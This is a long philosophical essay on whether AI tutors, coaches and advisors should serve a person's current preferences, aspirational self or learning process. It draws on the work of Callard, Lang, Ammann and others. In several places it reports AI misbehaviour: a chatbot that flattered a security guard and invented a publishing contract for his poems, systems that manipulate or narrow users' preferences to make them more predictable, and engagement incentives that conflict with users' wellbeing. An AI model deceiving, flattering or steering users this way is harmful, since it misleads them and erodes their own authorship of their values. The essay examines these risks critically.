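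These numbers don't identify the quartet-lover as the aspirational self. Carroll and colleagues show this with two examples that have the same mathematics. In one, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate now but welcome afterwards. In the other, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise, which she doesn't want to do while she is tired but is glad of afterwards. Many people would favor Bob's current preferences and Diana's later ones, but a rule based only on the rewards must treat the two cases the same way. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise holds that what alignment requires is undetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count.

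Defenders of the aspirational self reply that we can ask the student. Her rating of 2 measures how much she enjoys quartets, not how much she wants to come to love them. Carroll and colleagues accept that their framework can express such wishes only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another. Defenders of the current self could accept that amendment too, since she already has the wish to change.

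Ranking ambient music above quartets also requires comparing 108 with 96, which are totals from different selves. This assumes a common scale, on which a point of the ambient-lover's enjoyment equals a point of the quartet-lover's. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense, and they stay neutral. Without a common scale, a tutor who aims at satisfaction cannot choose between quartets and ambient music, but a tutor who serves the quartet-lover can, because all three totals he compares are hers.

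A compromise between selves also needs the common scale. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Richard Pettigrew suggests that someone facing a choice that will change her values should think of herself as a group of past, present and future selves and give some weight to each, perhaps a bit more to the present one. Suppose the tutor weighs the student's present self against the self that each kind of music would produce. Songs rank first if the present self gets more than three-eighths of the weight, and ambient music ranks first if it gets less. Quartets never rank first, because the calculation leaves out the student's aspiration.

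*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* suggests a reason to favor the ambient music. It argues that a person's well-being depends on how she feels about her life while she is leading it, not on how she would have felt about a life she never led. If the student never becomes a quartet-lover, it hardly matters that the quartet-lover would have looked down on ambient music. This could be right about well-being without settling what the tutor should do. A taxi driver isn't hired to choose the destination, even if he might improve his passenger's afternoon by taking her to a nicer town than the one she named.

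### Bad pictures of a better self

Lang accepts that a person's picture of her aspirational self may be vague, contradictory or romanticized. His one answer to all three problems is that the advisor can revise its models, and should do so through co-reasoning, in which advisor and user give each other reasons.

Aspirants are normally vague about what they want. If neither the user nor the data can settle a dispute about what she wants, Lang would have the advisor leave its models unchanged until it learns more. But it will presumably keep giving advice from the old model in the meantime. Queloz objects that a personalized advisor tries to predict something the person has to decide. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), he argues against personalization on the ground that truths in this area do not form a tidy system, which would make it risky to extend a person's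 known values to new cases. Lang replies that the objection applies only to advisors that dictate to their users. Lang's answer protects the user's right to decide, but the advisor still needs some picture of the quartet-lover the student is trying to become before it can measure a gap, and the student can supply only part of that picture.

The problem is less serious early on. Anyone who loves quartets can follow more than one instrument at a time, so the tutor can teach the student this skill before either of them knows whether she will prefer Haydn or Bartók. Later, when different versions of her aim call for different lessons, he will have to ask her again.

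Contradictory aims are harder to handle with a design that works by narrowing a gap. The father may want to be patient and also to have children who obey the first time he speaks. On an evening when they ignore him, pursuing one aim may set back the other. Lang's advisor would sensibly point out the discrepancy and ask him about it, but the father may not be confused. Lang accepts that some choices are hard because the options are on a par, and that the person has to make them himself. An advisor that made the father's aims consistent would be making such a choice for him.

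Pursuing a romanticized aspiration can leave a person worse off. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, and he would then find that he hated it. They also observe that people may aspire to states they can never reach. If the student never comes to love quartets, she will have spent twelve weeks on something worth 24 to her instead of something worth 72.

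Lang can say that the advisor should revise its model once the poet becomes miserable. He also borrows from Mill the idea that people give up a value more decisively after taking it seriously and being disappointed than after refusing it at the start. This is good advice about quartets, which the student can drop at Christmas, but poor advice about leaving a job or a marriage, because the disappointment comes too late to be useful. A helper who serves the aspirational self should therefore first look for trials that require little commitment. The would-be poet, for example, might spend a summer writing before he resigns.

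Lang illustrates repugnant aspirations with a sincere eugenicist who wants to eliminate disability, by forced sterilization if necessary. An advisor that helped this man get closer to his ideal would make him worse. Lang offers several replies, including accepting the risk in exchange for useful technology and blocking values far outside current moral debate, much as commercial chatbots already refuse to help with murder. He concedes that blocking such values would not stop the advisor from encouraging milder faults, such as vanity in a teenager who hopes to become an online influencer.

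The reply that Lang finds more compelling is that co-reasoning makes people examine themselves, and bad values may not survive much examination. He states this conditionally, and the condition probably does not hold for everyone. The eugenicist may have thought about his views for years and made them consistent. Lang also says that users need to justify to the advisor only the claim that their values have changed, not the values themselves. An advisor that follows this rule has little reason to ask the eugenicist whether his values are good. Blocking does more to protect other people, and it is justified by their interests, whatever the user aspires to. The aspirational view needs that limit from outside itself, as the current-self view did with the father's message.

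### Quartets, bedtime and the birthday dinner

In the fifth week, when the music student asks for film scores or exam practice, her tutor would stay with the quartets. He could respond to her boredom by playing one short movement and asking her to follow only the cello, or by finding a film score written for a quartet. If she seemed about to give up music, he might spend the hour on film scores, since a student who quits will not come to love anything he plays. He would do this to help her toward the quartets, whereas a tutor who served her current self would do it because she asked.

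The father's coach would not agree that anybody would have shouted. She might ask him what a patient father would have noticed at bedtime and what he could try tomorrow, but she should be careful about supplying the patient father's words herself. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) tested an AI tool that rewrites people's first-person accounts of their troubles more constructively. Participants found the new versions closer to their ideal selves but less true to their current selves. Ratings of how well the text matched their current selves fell by an average of 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 67.9% of participants reported a fall. A defender of the aspirational self would expect some such loss, because the words belong to someone the writer has not yet become. But participants also felt less ownership of the text, and a father who does not recognize himself in the coach's version of bedtime may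 not learn much from it.

The coach could also misidentify the problem. Queloz warns in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a commentary on Lang's design, that personalized advisors may turn structural injustices into challenges for the individual. Suppose the father shouts mainly on days when his employer has changed his shifts at short notice. A coach who considers only how far he is from being a patient father will work on his breathing and not address the shifts. Lang replies that this depends on the user's own values, and that a politically minded user could use an advisor to see such injustices more clearly. That does not help the father much if he has never considered that his shifts are part of the problem.

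The shy woman's companion would encourage her to go to the birthday dinner. It could help her think of something to ask the person beside her, or suggest that she stay for an hour. If she still wanted the excuse, a strict version of the view would have the companion refuse to write it. Lang is milder, at least about advice. His advisor may refuse to revise its model of her without good reason, but it may not veto her decisions or coerce her. A companion that followed Lang's view could tell her that the friend she hopes to be would go, or at least give the real reason for staying home, and then let her choose.

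Serving her aspirational self would also mean taking up less of her time. Lang finds it hard to imagine that an advisor would lead a user who aspired to be a more attentive spouse or father to spend less time with his family. The South Korean respondent who talked to Claude and lost a friend was using an ordinary assistant, but the case makes that outcome easier to imagine. Carroll and colleagues expect companies that build AI systems to have strong economic incentives that often conflict with users' well-being, and a company that profits when the shy woman spends her evenings at home has little reason to encourage her to go out to dinner.

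## The case for supporting the work of becoming, as a teacher does

When a student asks for film scores, a music tutor might switch to them, or might keep to quartets for the sake of the listener she may become. Either way, the tutor has decided whose taste the lesson should serve. Another tutor might instead ask what she heard in last week's movement and where she stopped following it. He wants her to get better at hearing and judging music. If she comes to hear quartets well, he has done his job even if she still prefers film scores.

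On this view, a helper should serve the activity of learning to value something. Much of the case for it is in Callard's account of aspiration, where aspirants look for help because they can see that their grasp of the value is incomplete. The banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens already knew what he wanted, and Callard remarks that one could tell his story without mentioning anyone who helped him. The music student, by contrast, can't tell whether she is listening well, so she defers to people who can.

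Callard also thinks that parents, teachers and lovers can typically change a person deeply only if she takes part, because they "assist, rather than substitute for" her own activity. Her participation matters because valuing, on Callard's account, involves feeling and motivation as well as belief, and Callard points out that judging that one ought to feel something does not tend to produce the feeling. The tutor might give the student an excellent argument that late Beethoven matters, and the student might accept every step and remain bored.

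### Socrates and Alcibiades

Alcibiades, a rich and gifted Athenian politician, is the best-known example of a student whom a great teacher failed to change. In Plato's *Symposium*, he says that Socrates makes him admit he neglects himself while he manages the affairs of Athens, and that only Socrates can make him feel ashamed. But when he leaves Socrates, he gives in to the crowd's admiration again. He has no answer to Socrates' arguments, so more arguments would hardly have helped.

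Callard explains the failure from Alcibiades' side. To him, following Socrates means giving up the life of honour, the only life he knows how to lead, for something he barely grasps. Lang draws on Callard to argue that every helper faces the same limit. A mentor cannot implant a love of music, just as Socrates could not persuade Alcibiades into virtue. Earlier in Plato's dialogue, Socrates jokes that it would be nice if wisdom ran from a fuller person into an emptier one, as water runs along a thread of wool between two cups.

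The case would prove less if Socrates simply taught Alcibiades badly. He was good at showing Alcibiades what was wrong with his life, but he seems to have given him little to practise. Xenophon, who also knew Socrates, offers another explanation. He claims that Alcibiades sought Socrates' company to become a better speaker and politician, and left as soon as he thought himself superior to his companions. If so, Alcibiades had an ambition rather than an aspiration, and Socrates was trying to teach him something he had not come to learn. Xenophon adds that Alcibiades behaved well for as long as he stayed close to Socrates. That ought to worry a teacher, because good conduct that lasts only while the teacher is nearby suggests that the student still depends on the teacher to maintain it.

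### Whether a teacher must love the subject

Suppose the music tutor is a retired cellist who no longer enjoys music. He teaches for the money and listens to nothing at home. He can still set standards, because he knows what a good listener would notice in a slow movement, and he can correct the student when she mistakes a variation for a new theme. He can also believe in her. Callard describes aspirants as struggling against messages, often internalised, that a kind of value is "not for you". The cellist needs a fair opinion of his student to tell her that she can learn to hear music despite growing up without it, but he doesn't need to care about Haydn. He may even find it easier than an enthusiast would to let her go when she no longer needs him, because he is not looking for disciples.

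He cannot show her someone who cares about the music. Callard's music lover takes joy in what she hears, has opinions about different performances, minds when she misses a concert and likes sharing music with her children. The student learns what she is aiming at partly by watching somebody live like this. According to Callard, aspirants rely on the people around them to love what they are struggling to love themselves.

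But not everyone around an aspirant has to be her teacher. The cellist could correct the student, and she could learn by example from the woman in the next seat, who has held the same concert subscription for thirty years. Callard also mentions fellow learners, with whom aspirants commiserate and compete. So somebody in the student's life probably has to love music, but a teacher who doesn't can still help her honestly by sending her to people who do.

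### A tutor that may value nothing

Whether AI systems value anything is an open question. An AI tutor that doesn't is in much the same position as the cellist and can do many of the same things. It can explain what to listen for, correct mistakes at any hour and go over the same eight bars without losing patience. It has learned from many people who loved music and wrote about it, so it can pass on what a violinist noticed about a passage after playing it for years. Plenty of people have come to love music through books and recordings, which don't value anything.

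An AI can also ask good questions without caring about the answers. *Thinking Assistants* (2023) describes a language-model assistant that asks the kind of questions an expert would ask, instead of giving answers as an ordinary chatbot would. Its designers had people such as life coaches in mind and hypothesised that expert questions would lead users to reflect more deeply.

There are good reasons to doubt that this is enough. The cellist once loved music and remembers what it was like, whereas a language model knows music mainly through what people have written about it. A student can learn to talk about quartets as music lovers do without enjoying them, and a tutor that works mostly with words may reward the student for the talk alone. A person's enthusiasm is also evidence that the music is worthwhile, because somebody who has devoted forty years to string quartets has probably found something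 good in them. An AI could produce the same enthusiasm for ambient music on request, so its enthusiasm is very weak evidence.

On Callard's account, the wish for a teacher's approval helps keep a music student going until she values the music enough to continue for its own sake. An AI's praise may not motivate her if she thinks it doesn't care how she does, and if she wrongly thinks it cares, her motivation depends on a mistake.

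These objections apply mainly to the tutor as an example and as a source of approval, not to most of its explaining and correcting. An AI tutor could partly answer them by telling the student that many listeners have loved this movement and showing her what one of them wrote, without claiming to love it too. It could also suggest that she join an amateur choir. The objections are much stronger against an AI that replaces all the musical people in her life than against one she uses between concerts.

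### What the coach knows and cannot simply tell

Correction is more delicate when the learner is studying himself. After a month of conversations, the father's coach may have noticed that he shouts when his children ignore him, and hardly ever when they misbehave. She could tell him this, but Doyle (2020), in *Aiding self-knowledge*, holds that people must reach some self-knowledge on their own and cannot get it from someone else's testimony. Yet people often turn to an expert partly because she is likely to know their minds. Doyle therefore asks what the expert's knowledge is like if she cannot simply pass it on.

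The father's case suggests an answer. If he takes the coach's word for it, he learns something true about himself. But at half past seven, being ignored will still look like defiance to him. He needs to recognise the feeling as it starts, and he can learn to do that only by going back over his own evenings. Some of what the coach sees may also not be true of him yet. She may think he would become interested in his daughter's struggle with her socks if he slowed down enough to watch, but telling him so cannot make him interested.

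Other people's views of the father are still useful. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that people can learn about themselves from friends and relatives who know them well, as well as from introspection. He imagines a mother asking her son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel breaking bad news to patients several times a month. Her question conveys her opinion, but he has to picture himself in the job to answer it. Brown adds that recommendations help most when people understand the reasons for them. The coach could follow both pieces of advice by telling the father that, by his own account, he was ignored before four of his last five bad evenings, and asking what he makes of it. He can check this against his memory and tell her if she is wrong.

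### More authority than flattery, less than a verdict

Lang's co-reasoning advisor has a role of this kind. He designed it to bring users closer to their aspirational selves, but he wants it to talk to them much as a teacher would. It has more authority than a flatterer and less than someone who substitutes his own judgment for the user's. The advisor can compare a person's behaviour over long periods, while the user knows her life firsthand and hears what the people in it think of her. Either can doubt the other's claims but must be able to explain why.

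If the father reports a bad evening, a flatterer agrees that anybody would have shouted, and a substitute tells him what his problem is and what to do about it. A co-reasoner might remind him that he said in May that shouting frightens the children, and ask whether he sees this evening differently. (Lang adds rules about how much a user must prove when she claims to have changed her mind.)

Callard's own argument shows a limit of co-reasoning. She holds that someone who checks her values for consistency can conclude that she ought to value something without thereby coming to value it. Two parties exchanging reasons would reach the same limit. The father may sincerely agree that he should take more interest in the socks and find the next day that he still takes none. Besides conversation, he needs practice at bedtime. Lang seems to accept this, since he expects many advisors to send their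 users to have experiences outside the chat.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make a related proposal for AI systems in general. The group, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants AI to support human flourishing in a "user-authored" way. Under what they call consented guidance, users authorise a system to help them align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals. Guidance becomes imposition if someone else defines or enforces those goals. They compare the relationship to hiring a lawyer or a doctor, where the client benefits from expert judgment and keeps the final choice.

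The comparison fits ambition and self-cultivation better than it fits aspiration, as Callard's contrast between aspirants and patients implies. The music student can set her goal only in outline, and she wants help filling in the rest.

In practice, Laukkonen and colleagues propose changes at most stages of building an AI model:

- Developers would give the model more examples of considerate conversation and of ethical thought from different cultures, and would build filters that can tell moral depth from politeness.
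- They would also train it on exchanges that stretch over long periods, so that it learns when to disagree, when to defer and when to step back.
- The model's memory would distinguish a person's long-term projects from her impulsive requests, and could give the projects priority.
- Evaluators would follow users over time to find out whether the system is a scaffold for growth or a crutch, tracking their autonomy, skill and resilience as well as their mood. Because such data are hard to collect, they would also look for quicker signs, such as whether the system helps someone finish a task while building the skill to do it alone.

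Laukkonen and colleagues present parts of this research agenda as speculative. The proposals for evaluation are the most useful to a teacher, because they measure what a person can do without the system. The tutor could easily apply them to question six by setting a similar problem the following week and offering no hints. Learning to love music is much harder to score. The memory proposal is more troubling, because a system that puts projects ahead of impulsive requests has to decide which requests are impulsive. The student's request for film scores might be the beginning of a change of mind. The agenda leaves open when a system may resist what a person says she wants in order to serve her longer-term flourishing.

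### Steering under a gentler name

Critics can say that this is just a more polite form of steering, because questions lead people too. A coach who asks the father what his daughter wanted at bedtime will lead him to a different idea of patience than a coach who asks what kind of day he had. *Constructive Alignment* collects research that supports the critics. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, and their preferences vary with whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options. The paper concludes that eliciting a preference already influences it. It also reports that making a choice is most likely to change people's preferences when those preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand, as an aspirant's usually are.

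Lang doubts that even Socrates was neutral, since something had to determine which questions he asked. He also describes an "Interference Problem" for his own advisor. A user may defer to the advisor because it seems to know more about her than she does. She may then accept a false claim about herself and make it true by living up to it.

Lang replies that an advisor with no influence would be useless, and that advertisers, friends and family already influence people, often without asking. This shows that some influence is unavoidable, but not that an advisor's influence is acceptable, and advertisers are a weak example to use in its defence. He makes a better, practical suggestion that users could decide how strongly their advisors may push them, with advisors holding back by default. He admits that people may struggle to predict how a personalised advisor will affect them, so they would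 be consenting to something they only partly understand.

Someone who favours teaching should probably concede that teachers steer, since the tutor chooses the pieces and the questions. But unlike a tutor who serves the aspirational self, he doesn't count it as a failure if his student learns to hear quartets well and still turns them down, so he has less reason to slant his questions. He still has to judge whether she hears them well, and anyone who loves quartets will be tempted to think that a person who dislikes them hasn't listened properly. He could guard against this by agreeing with her in the first week on what would count as a fair hearing, perhaps ten works over one winter, and keeping to it.

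### People who only want the answer

The classmate who took music appreciation for the grade would find this tutor maddening. So would anyone who has to finish a letter by five o'clock and is asked a series of thoughtful questions about what she hopes it will achieve. Teaching someone who only wants a result wastes her time and is a little insulting. Even an aspirant is learning to value only a few things at once, so the music student may want her tax return finished without learning anything about tax.

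Teaching is the right kind of help only for someone who wants to learn. The helper has to ask the person whether she wants to and accept her answer, so her current self decides whether the teaching begins. Laukkonen and colleagues allow for this. They expect some people to want a system that simply follows instructions, and they want others to be able to choose one that fosters their long-term development.

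In teaching, a request for a result need not set off a contest between two selves. When the learner wants the answer to question six at eleven at night, her tutor can give it to her and start the next lesson with a similar problem. Good teachers often let tired pupils off and come back to the point later. If a pupil keeps asking for answers, the problems have probably been too hard or too dull, and a good teacher would change them rather than keep giving answers or start refusing. Trials are needed to find out whether AI tutors can do this.

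### When to let go

Callard compares an aspirant to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who gradually comes to rely on her own balance instead of her helper's support. A helper who intends the child to ride alone supports her differently from the start.

The music tutor could play two recordings of the same movement and ask the student which she would rather hear again, without revealing his own preference until she answers. If she wants film scores that week, he can play one and ask what the strings are doing under the dialogue. At first he chooses the music. Later she picks from what he suggests, and eventually she brings her own. He can stop when she disagrees with him about a performance and can point to the bars that changed her mind. He should also stop if she has spent the winter on quartets and does not want to continue.

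The father's coach would go through a bad evening with him step by step, neither scolding him nor telling him that anybody would have shouted. She has a special reason to withdraw, because a weekly conversation about his progress keeps his attention on himself, and aspirants tend to focus on themselves anyway. Over time she could ask more about what the children did and less about how he did. Once he can reconstruct a bad evening without her, they might meet monthly, and they could finish when he usually notices his irritation early enough to do something about it. She has stayed too long if he starts bringing his remorse to her instead of apologising to the children.

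The shy woman's companion could ask what she dreads about the birthday dinner. Good friends turn down invitations too, and she may never have learned to do it kindly. So the companion might help her write that she can't face a crowd on Friday and would like to take her friend to lunch on Sunday. If she still wants the invented excuse, this view gives less guidance. Missing one dinner will not end her efforts, but a convincing lie is poor practice for friendship. The companion should probably tell her so and leave her to write the excuse herself.

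The assistant should begin to withdraw sooner than the tutor or the coach because it can give her so little practice at being a friend. She doesn't have to work around its schedule or remember its birthday. It can help her prepare for lunch with her friend and ask afterwards how it went. When she starts telling it news she could tell her friend, it should suggest that she call the friend. If she doesn't open the app for a week, it shouldn't message her to say it missed her.

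## The case against letting an AI fill in the aspiration

Whether an AI coach follows the father's instructions, serves the man he hopes to be or teaches him, it needs some idea of what patience is to help him become more patient. His own idea is incomplete, and if he talks to the coach most evenings, the coach will probably fill in the rest. People who hold the fourth view think an AI should not do this. They want him to learn what patience is from his own evenings and from the people he lives with.

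Suppose a father who wants to be more patient uses an AI coach, and his daughter asks for a fourth bedtime story. He could be calm and say no without raising his voice, be tolerant and not much mind the late bedtime, or be compliant and read the story. He might call any of these patience, but the coach has to pick something he can practise day to day, so say it picks calm. It teaches him to breathe out before he answers and asks him every night whether he raised his voice. He reports raising it on five evenings in the first week and on one in the eighth. He is pleased with his progress, and his children presumably are too, but he now thinks of patience as not raising his voice.

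Nobody lied to the father, and he agreed to every step, but he has stopped exploring what patience means because he has nearly finished by the only measure he uses. He might have discovered that it has more to do with being interested in his daughter. His chart would have looked just as good if the coach had chosen compliance as the goal and counted arguments.

Most customers can catch this kind of mistake, as when someone who ordered a blue sofa receives a green one. But the father had no definite picture of patience to compare with the coach's version. Asking him afterwards won't help much, because if he has learned to call giving in "patience", he will report that the coaching worked. On Callard's account, the later self sets the standard for the aspirant's efforts, but that standard is a poor check on the coach if the coach designed the later self.

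An AI can very quickly supply a definite picture of what a person aspires to. *AI for life strategy advice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one user's trial of several AI advice tools. In that trial, a coaching app called Auren told the user, with little justification, that they were pursuing too many goals. The app offers two personalities, one warm and one tough, and both gave much the same diagnosis. The user noticed that the app had not considered whether the goals might share a purpose. Someone less sure of their goals might have started dropping some.

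The father's chart is an example of what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. A person with a rich or still developing value meets a simplified version of it, often a number, which then takes over her reasoning. For example, she buys a step counter for her health, and months later she is pacing the kitchen at midnight to reach ten thousand steps. An established music lover is fairly safe from this because she can tell that a thirty-day listening streak is not what she loves about music, whereas the music student can't tell yet. The father still learns more by counting the evenings when he shouted than by trusting his memory, but the count becomes a problem when he mistakes it for patience itself.

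### Fourteen words about a school in 2040

The coach can also affect which versions of patience the father thinks of. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, borrow the term "affordance" from ecological psychology, which studies how creatures perceive what their surroundings offer them to do. A flight of stairs affords climbing to most adults, but not to someone in a wheelchair. An aspirational affordance is a way of living or being that a story, an image or an AI system makes imaginable to someone. It also depends on the person. A novel offers nothing to someone who cannot read, and a student can see the career that a college advertisement promises but turn it down for lack of money.

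Novels and advertisements have always shaped what people hope for, so Fazelpour and Magnani give three reasons to look harder at AI:

- AI is more potent and less public. A chatbot adapts to the person and tries to persuade her, and it does so in private. A whole country can argue about a television father, but nobody else hears what the coach tells this one.
- Its influence is "ecological", meaning that it changes the whole setting in which people form their hopes. Screenwriters, advertisers and scientists use AI as well, so a man who never opens a chatbot may still meet its idea of fatherhood in a film. Each writer may get more ideas from AI while writers as a group end up with less variety.
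- A few companies control it. Among many publishers and studios, one odd ideal has plenty of competition, but with only a handful of models even an accidental pattern can come to look like the norm.

Fazelpour and Magnani use the term "aspirational harm" for what happens when AI distorts or shrinks the stock of concepts, images and stories that people draw on, so that a group finds it harder to imagine who its members could be or how they might get there. A language model that associates "CEO" with men stereotypes women, which researchers call a representational harm. If an employer uses the model to screen applicants, some women may also miss out on jobs, which is an allocative harm. If a girl reads the model's output and as a result never considers running a company, that is an aspirational harm. They argue that this can happen even when the pictures are accurate and flattering. For example,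 a stream of images of women as good nurturers narrows what a woman might imagine becoming.

The first case study is an AI careers adviser that has already been corrected for bias. It shows girls many successful women in science, but all of them are resilient people who thrive in male-dominated workplaces. A girl who is good at chemistry but not especially resilient may conclude that chemistry isn't for her.

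In the second, Fazelpour and Magnani asked the image generator DALL-E for a picture of "Iranian girls standing in front of their school in 2040", with some variations. They chose Iran because schoolgirls there had joined the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests against compulsory hijab and for wider freedoms. The system expanded one 14-word request into a description of about 120 words, with drones, vertical gardens, self-cleaning uniforms and hijabs fitted with interactive displays. The samples changed almost all the technology but showed none of the political change the protesters wanted.

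In the third case, search summaries and writing tools can present some explanations of social problems as the normal ones. A company or a government may order this. It may also happen without an order, because training favours typical answers or because the training data contains many defences of the way things are. Someone who keeps reading that an arrangement is inevitable is less likely to imagine changing it.

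The evidence in these cases is thin. The careers adviser is hypothetical, though Fazelpour and Magnani cite research in which language models gave stereotyped descriptions of groups. They say the DALL-E test was informal and not an audit, and image generators have changed a good deal since. For the third case, they cite experiments in which biased AI text changed people's opinions, often without their noticing, but opinions about policy are different from hopes for one's own life. None of the three cases shows an AI's output changing a person's aspirations, and Fazelpour and Magnani say that this effect depends on who the person is.

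They also concentrate on harms that reinforce injustice between groups, which the father's case need not involve. But the school picture is a clear example of filling in. Somebody typed a short, vague request about the future, and the system had to choose what would change and what would stay the same. "Help me become more patient" is an even shorter request, and an AI would have to make similar choices to answer it.

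### The guard who wrote poems

Ji describes a man in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts as a security guard and wrote poems in his spare time. He showed them to a chatbot, which answered at length, as few people in his life did, and praised them. Over several months it told him that his poems deserved to be inscribed in public, offered him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and a 30 percent royalty, and named a place in his town where he could meet an agent to sign it. He prepared carefully and went, but no agent came. Eventually he realised that the chatbot had invented the contract. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

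Much of what went wrong here came from the chatbot's false statements, and a truthful chatbot would have spared him the journey. But the chatbot also gave him a picture of success as a poet that included a contract, a royalty and an inscription. He might have wanted those things anyway, or he might have been content with two or three careful readers.

In Ji's other example, which involves no deception, a student chooses computer science because AI has made it look like a good bet. Meanwhile, AI is automating the simple programming tasks that junior staff used to do. Ji sees an "illusion of opting" in both cases. A person seems to opt, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, while her ability to make such a life-changing choice weakens. Ji stresses that this can happen even to someone with plenty of options.

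This ability is close to what the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai called the capacity to aspire. People learn to find their way toward a future from institutions, role models, other people's recognition and chances to try things out, and some people get far more of these than others. These influences are usually slow and untidy, and they contradict each other. Ji worries that AI compresses them into one quick, coherent path that feels self-chosen before the person has tested it.

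Ji proposes three requirements. *Existential honesty* means that a system should disclose what it cannot know, which values its advice assumes, and which alternatives its advice makes harder to see. Telling the computer science student that she has an 80 percent chance of finding a job would not meet this requirement, even if the figure were accurate, because it leaves out what the working life would come to mean to her. *Ecological rationality* means fitting advice to a person's circumstances. A student with well-connected parents can weigh a recommendation against other opinions, while a student without them may treat it as her only guidance. *Counterfactual reparation* concerns the paths people gave up. Institutions should record the assumptions behind an AI's recommendation and, if the recommended path turns out badly, let people revisit the decision and help them return to what they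 left.

Counterfactual reparation would be hard to carry out. The student's mother might have recommended computer science too, and nobody would expect her to pay for a second degree. It would also be hard to establish what life someone would otherwise have led. Existential honesty is much easier. The father's coach could meet much of that requirement by saying, "I'm treating patience as staying calm, but some people mean something different by it." The father would probably listen the first time, but he would be skipping the sentence by the thirtieth.

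### Daniel, Elsa and Finley

Someone who objects to AI's influence on aspirations has to explain which influences are acceptable. In a series of posts from October 2023, Nora Ammann proposed judging a change in a person's values by how it happened, regardless of whether the new values are good. A change is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it herself and can slow, stop or redirect it. Ammann takes the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where people ask whether a government came to power in the right way as well as whether it governs well.

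Ammann imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel fell asleep at a concert, suspected that he was missing something, and spent several weeks listening until he heard it. Elsa joined a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley had no interest in jazz until a recommender system kept suggesting videos about it, and now reads books on jazz and goes to concerts. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. Finley's falls somewhere in between, because the platform pursued its own profit and perhaps encouraged a compulsion, but didn't use drugs or coercive persuasion as the cult did.

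The father starts out like Daniel, with an inkling of his own, and gradually becomes more like Finley. He can stop using the coach whenever he likes. But to redirect the process, he would have to notice that it was taking him somewhere he didn't want to go, and for that he needs another idea of patience to compare it with. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point and expects to refine it with cases from parenting and education. One refinement would be to ask whether the person has encountered any alternative to the picture she is working toward.

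Ammann warns of two opposite dangers, one of which is that AI may cause illegitimate change. A system that predicts what people want can improve its score by making them easier to predict, so an assistant might get better at ordering someone's dinner by narrowing his tastes to burgers and fries. This can happen without anyone intending it. A recommender that only picks what a person is most likely to click next is less of a worry because it doesn't plan ahead, although it can still narrow people's tastes as a side effect.

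AI may also block legitimate change. Ammann's example is George, who asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant works from a fixed list of what he already values, it will keep suggesting hobbies that suit the person he has been. Ammann draws on Nguyen's idea of value collapse, which helps explain why capture lasts. When people focus on a stated measure, they stop noticing what it leaves out and lose the chance to correct the measure. A manager reading job applications may notice a quality she hadn't thought to ask for, which software scoring them against her original criteria would miss.

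The father's chart does both kinds of damage, since it moved him toward a version of patience he hadn't chosen and then kept him from finding another. These dangers are a problem for the other views too. An assistant that serves only a person's present wishes may do to her what George's assistant does to him, and one guided by the self she aspires to be may impose a self it invented. It also isn't safe for the coach to refuse to discuss what patience is, because the father may still take his idea of it from his parenting videos.

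### Parents do it too

The father got his first idea of patience from his parents. They didn't ask his permission, and as a child he couldn't escape their influence the way an adult can close an app. Teachers, employers and people who sell things to parents have since added to that idea. Ji grants that such influences always shape aspiration, and Lang concludes that the question is usually how to influence someone rather than whether to.

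Lang expects the severity of his Interference Problem to depend on how often someone uses the advisor, how it talks to her, and how impressionable or isolated she is. She might consult it occasionally and not take it very seriously, or she might trust it the way Otto trusts his notebook in a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and relies on the notebook in place of his memory. The advisor might keep to plainly worded facts or play on her biases and moods.

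But if what matters is how the father is influenced, the coach compares badly with the people around him, because it is a single voice and can't see his children. His mother, wife and neighbour disagree about patience, and he can watch how each of them behaves with a tired child. They can also tell him that he has become oddly quiet at bedtime.

Lang hopes that many personalized assistants, each following its own user, would be safer than one central system steering everybody. Fazelpour and Magnani doubt that personalization helps much when a few companies build the underlying models. Their doubt applies especially to aspirants. A personalized coach can tailor its advice to what the father has said and done. On anything he hasn't worked out yet, it has to rely on the model's defaults, which are the same for every parent who uses it.

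The reply about parents and teachers is stronger for people who have few such influences. The guard turned to a chatbot because hardly anyone else would discuss his poems. A rule that AI must leave aspirations to the people in someone's life would have left him without help. Defenders of the rule can say that he needed readers and a good chatbot would have helped him find a magazine or a writing group. That is sensible, but a man on twelve-hour shifts may not get to many meetings. People with few guides have the most to lose from a bad picture, but they also have a lot to gain from a decent one, and Ji writes much more about the loss than the gain.

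### What the agent must decide

Queloz's objection to personalized advisors rests on a contrast between values and other subjects. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) starts from the idea that truths in many fields fit together, so a language model can use what it has learned to fill in what it hasn't. A model that has learned enough chemistry can often work out how an unfamiliar compound will behave. Answers to questions about what to value may not fit together in this way. Someone may care about both honesty and kindness, and neither value settles what she should do when the truth would hurt. To the extent that the answers don't fit together, Queloz argues, models will do worse at such questions, and people will have to do more of the work themselves.

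In *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, Leuenberger (2025) used this argument against advisors fitted to one person. Queloz took up the point in his reply and added that advisors built on general moral views have their own limits. The father's case supports Queloz's complaint that a personalized model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Suppose the coach has read everything the father has typed for a year and can predict with 90 percent accuracy what he will do when his children ignore him, which is shout. The prediction is based on a record of the habits he wants to lose, and that record contains very little about the father he is trying to become.

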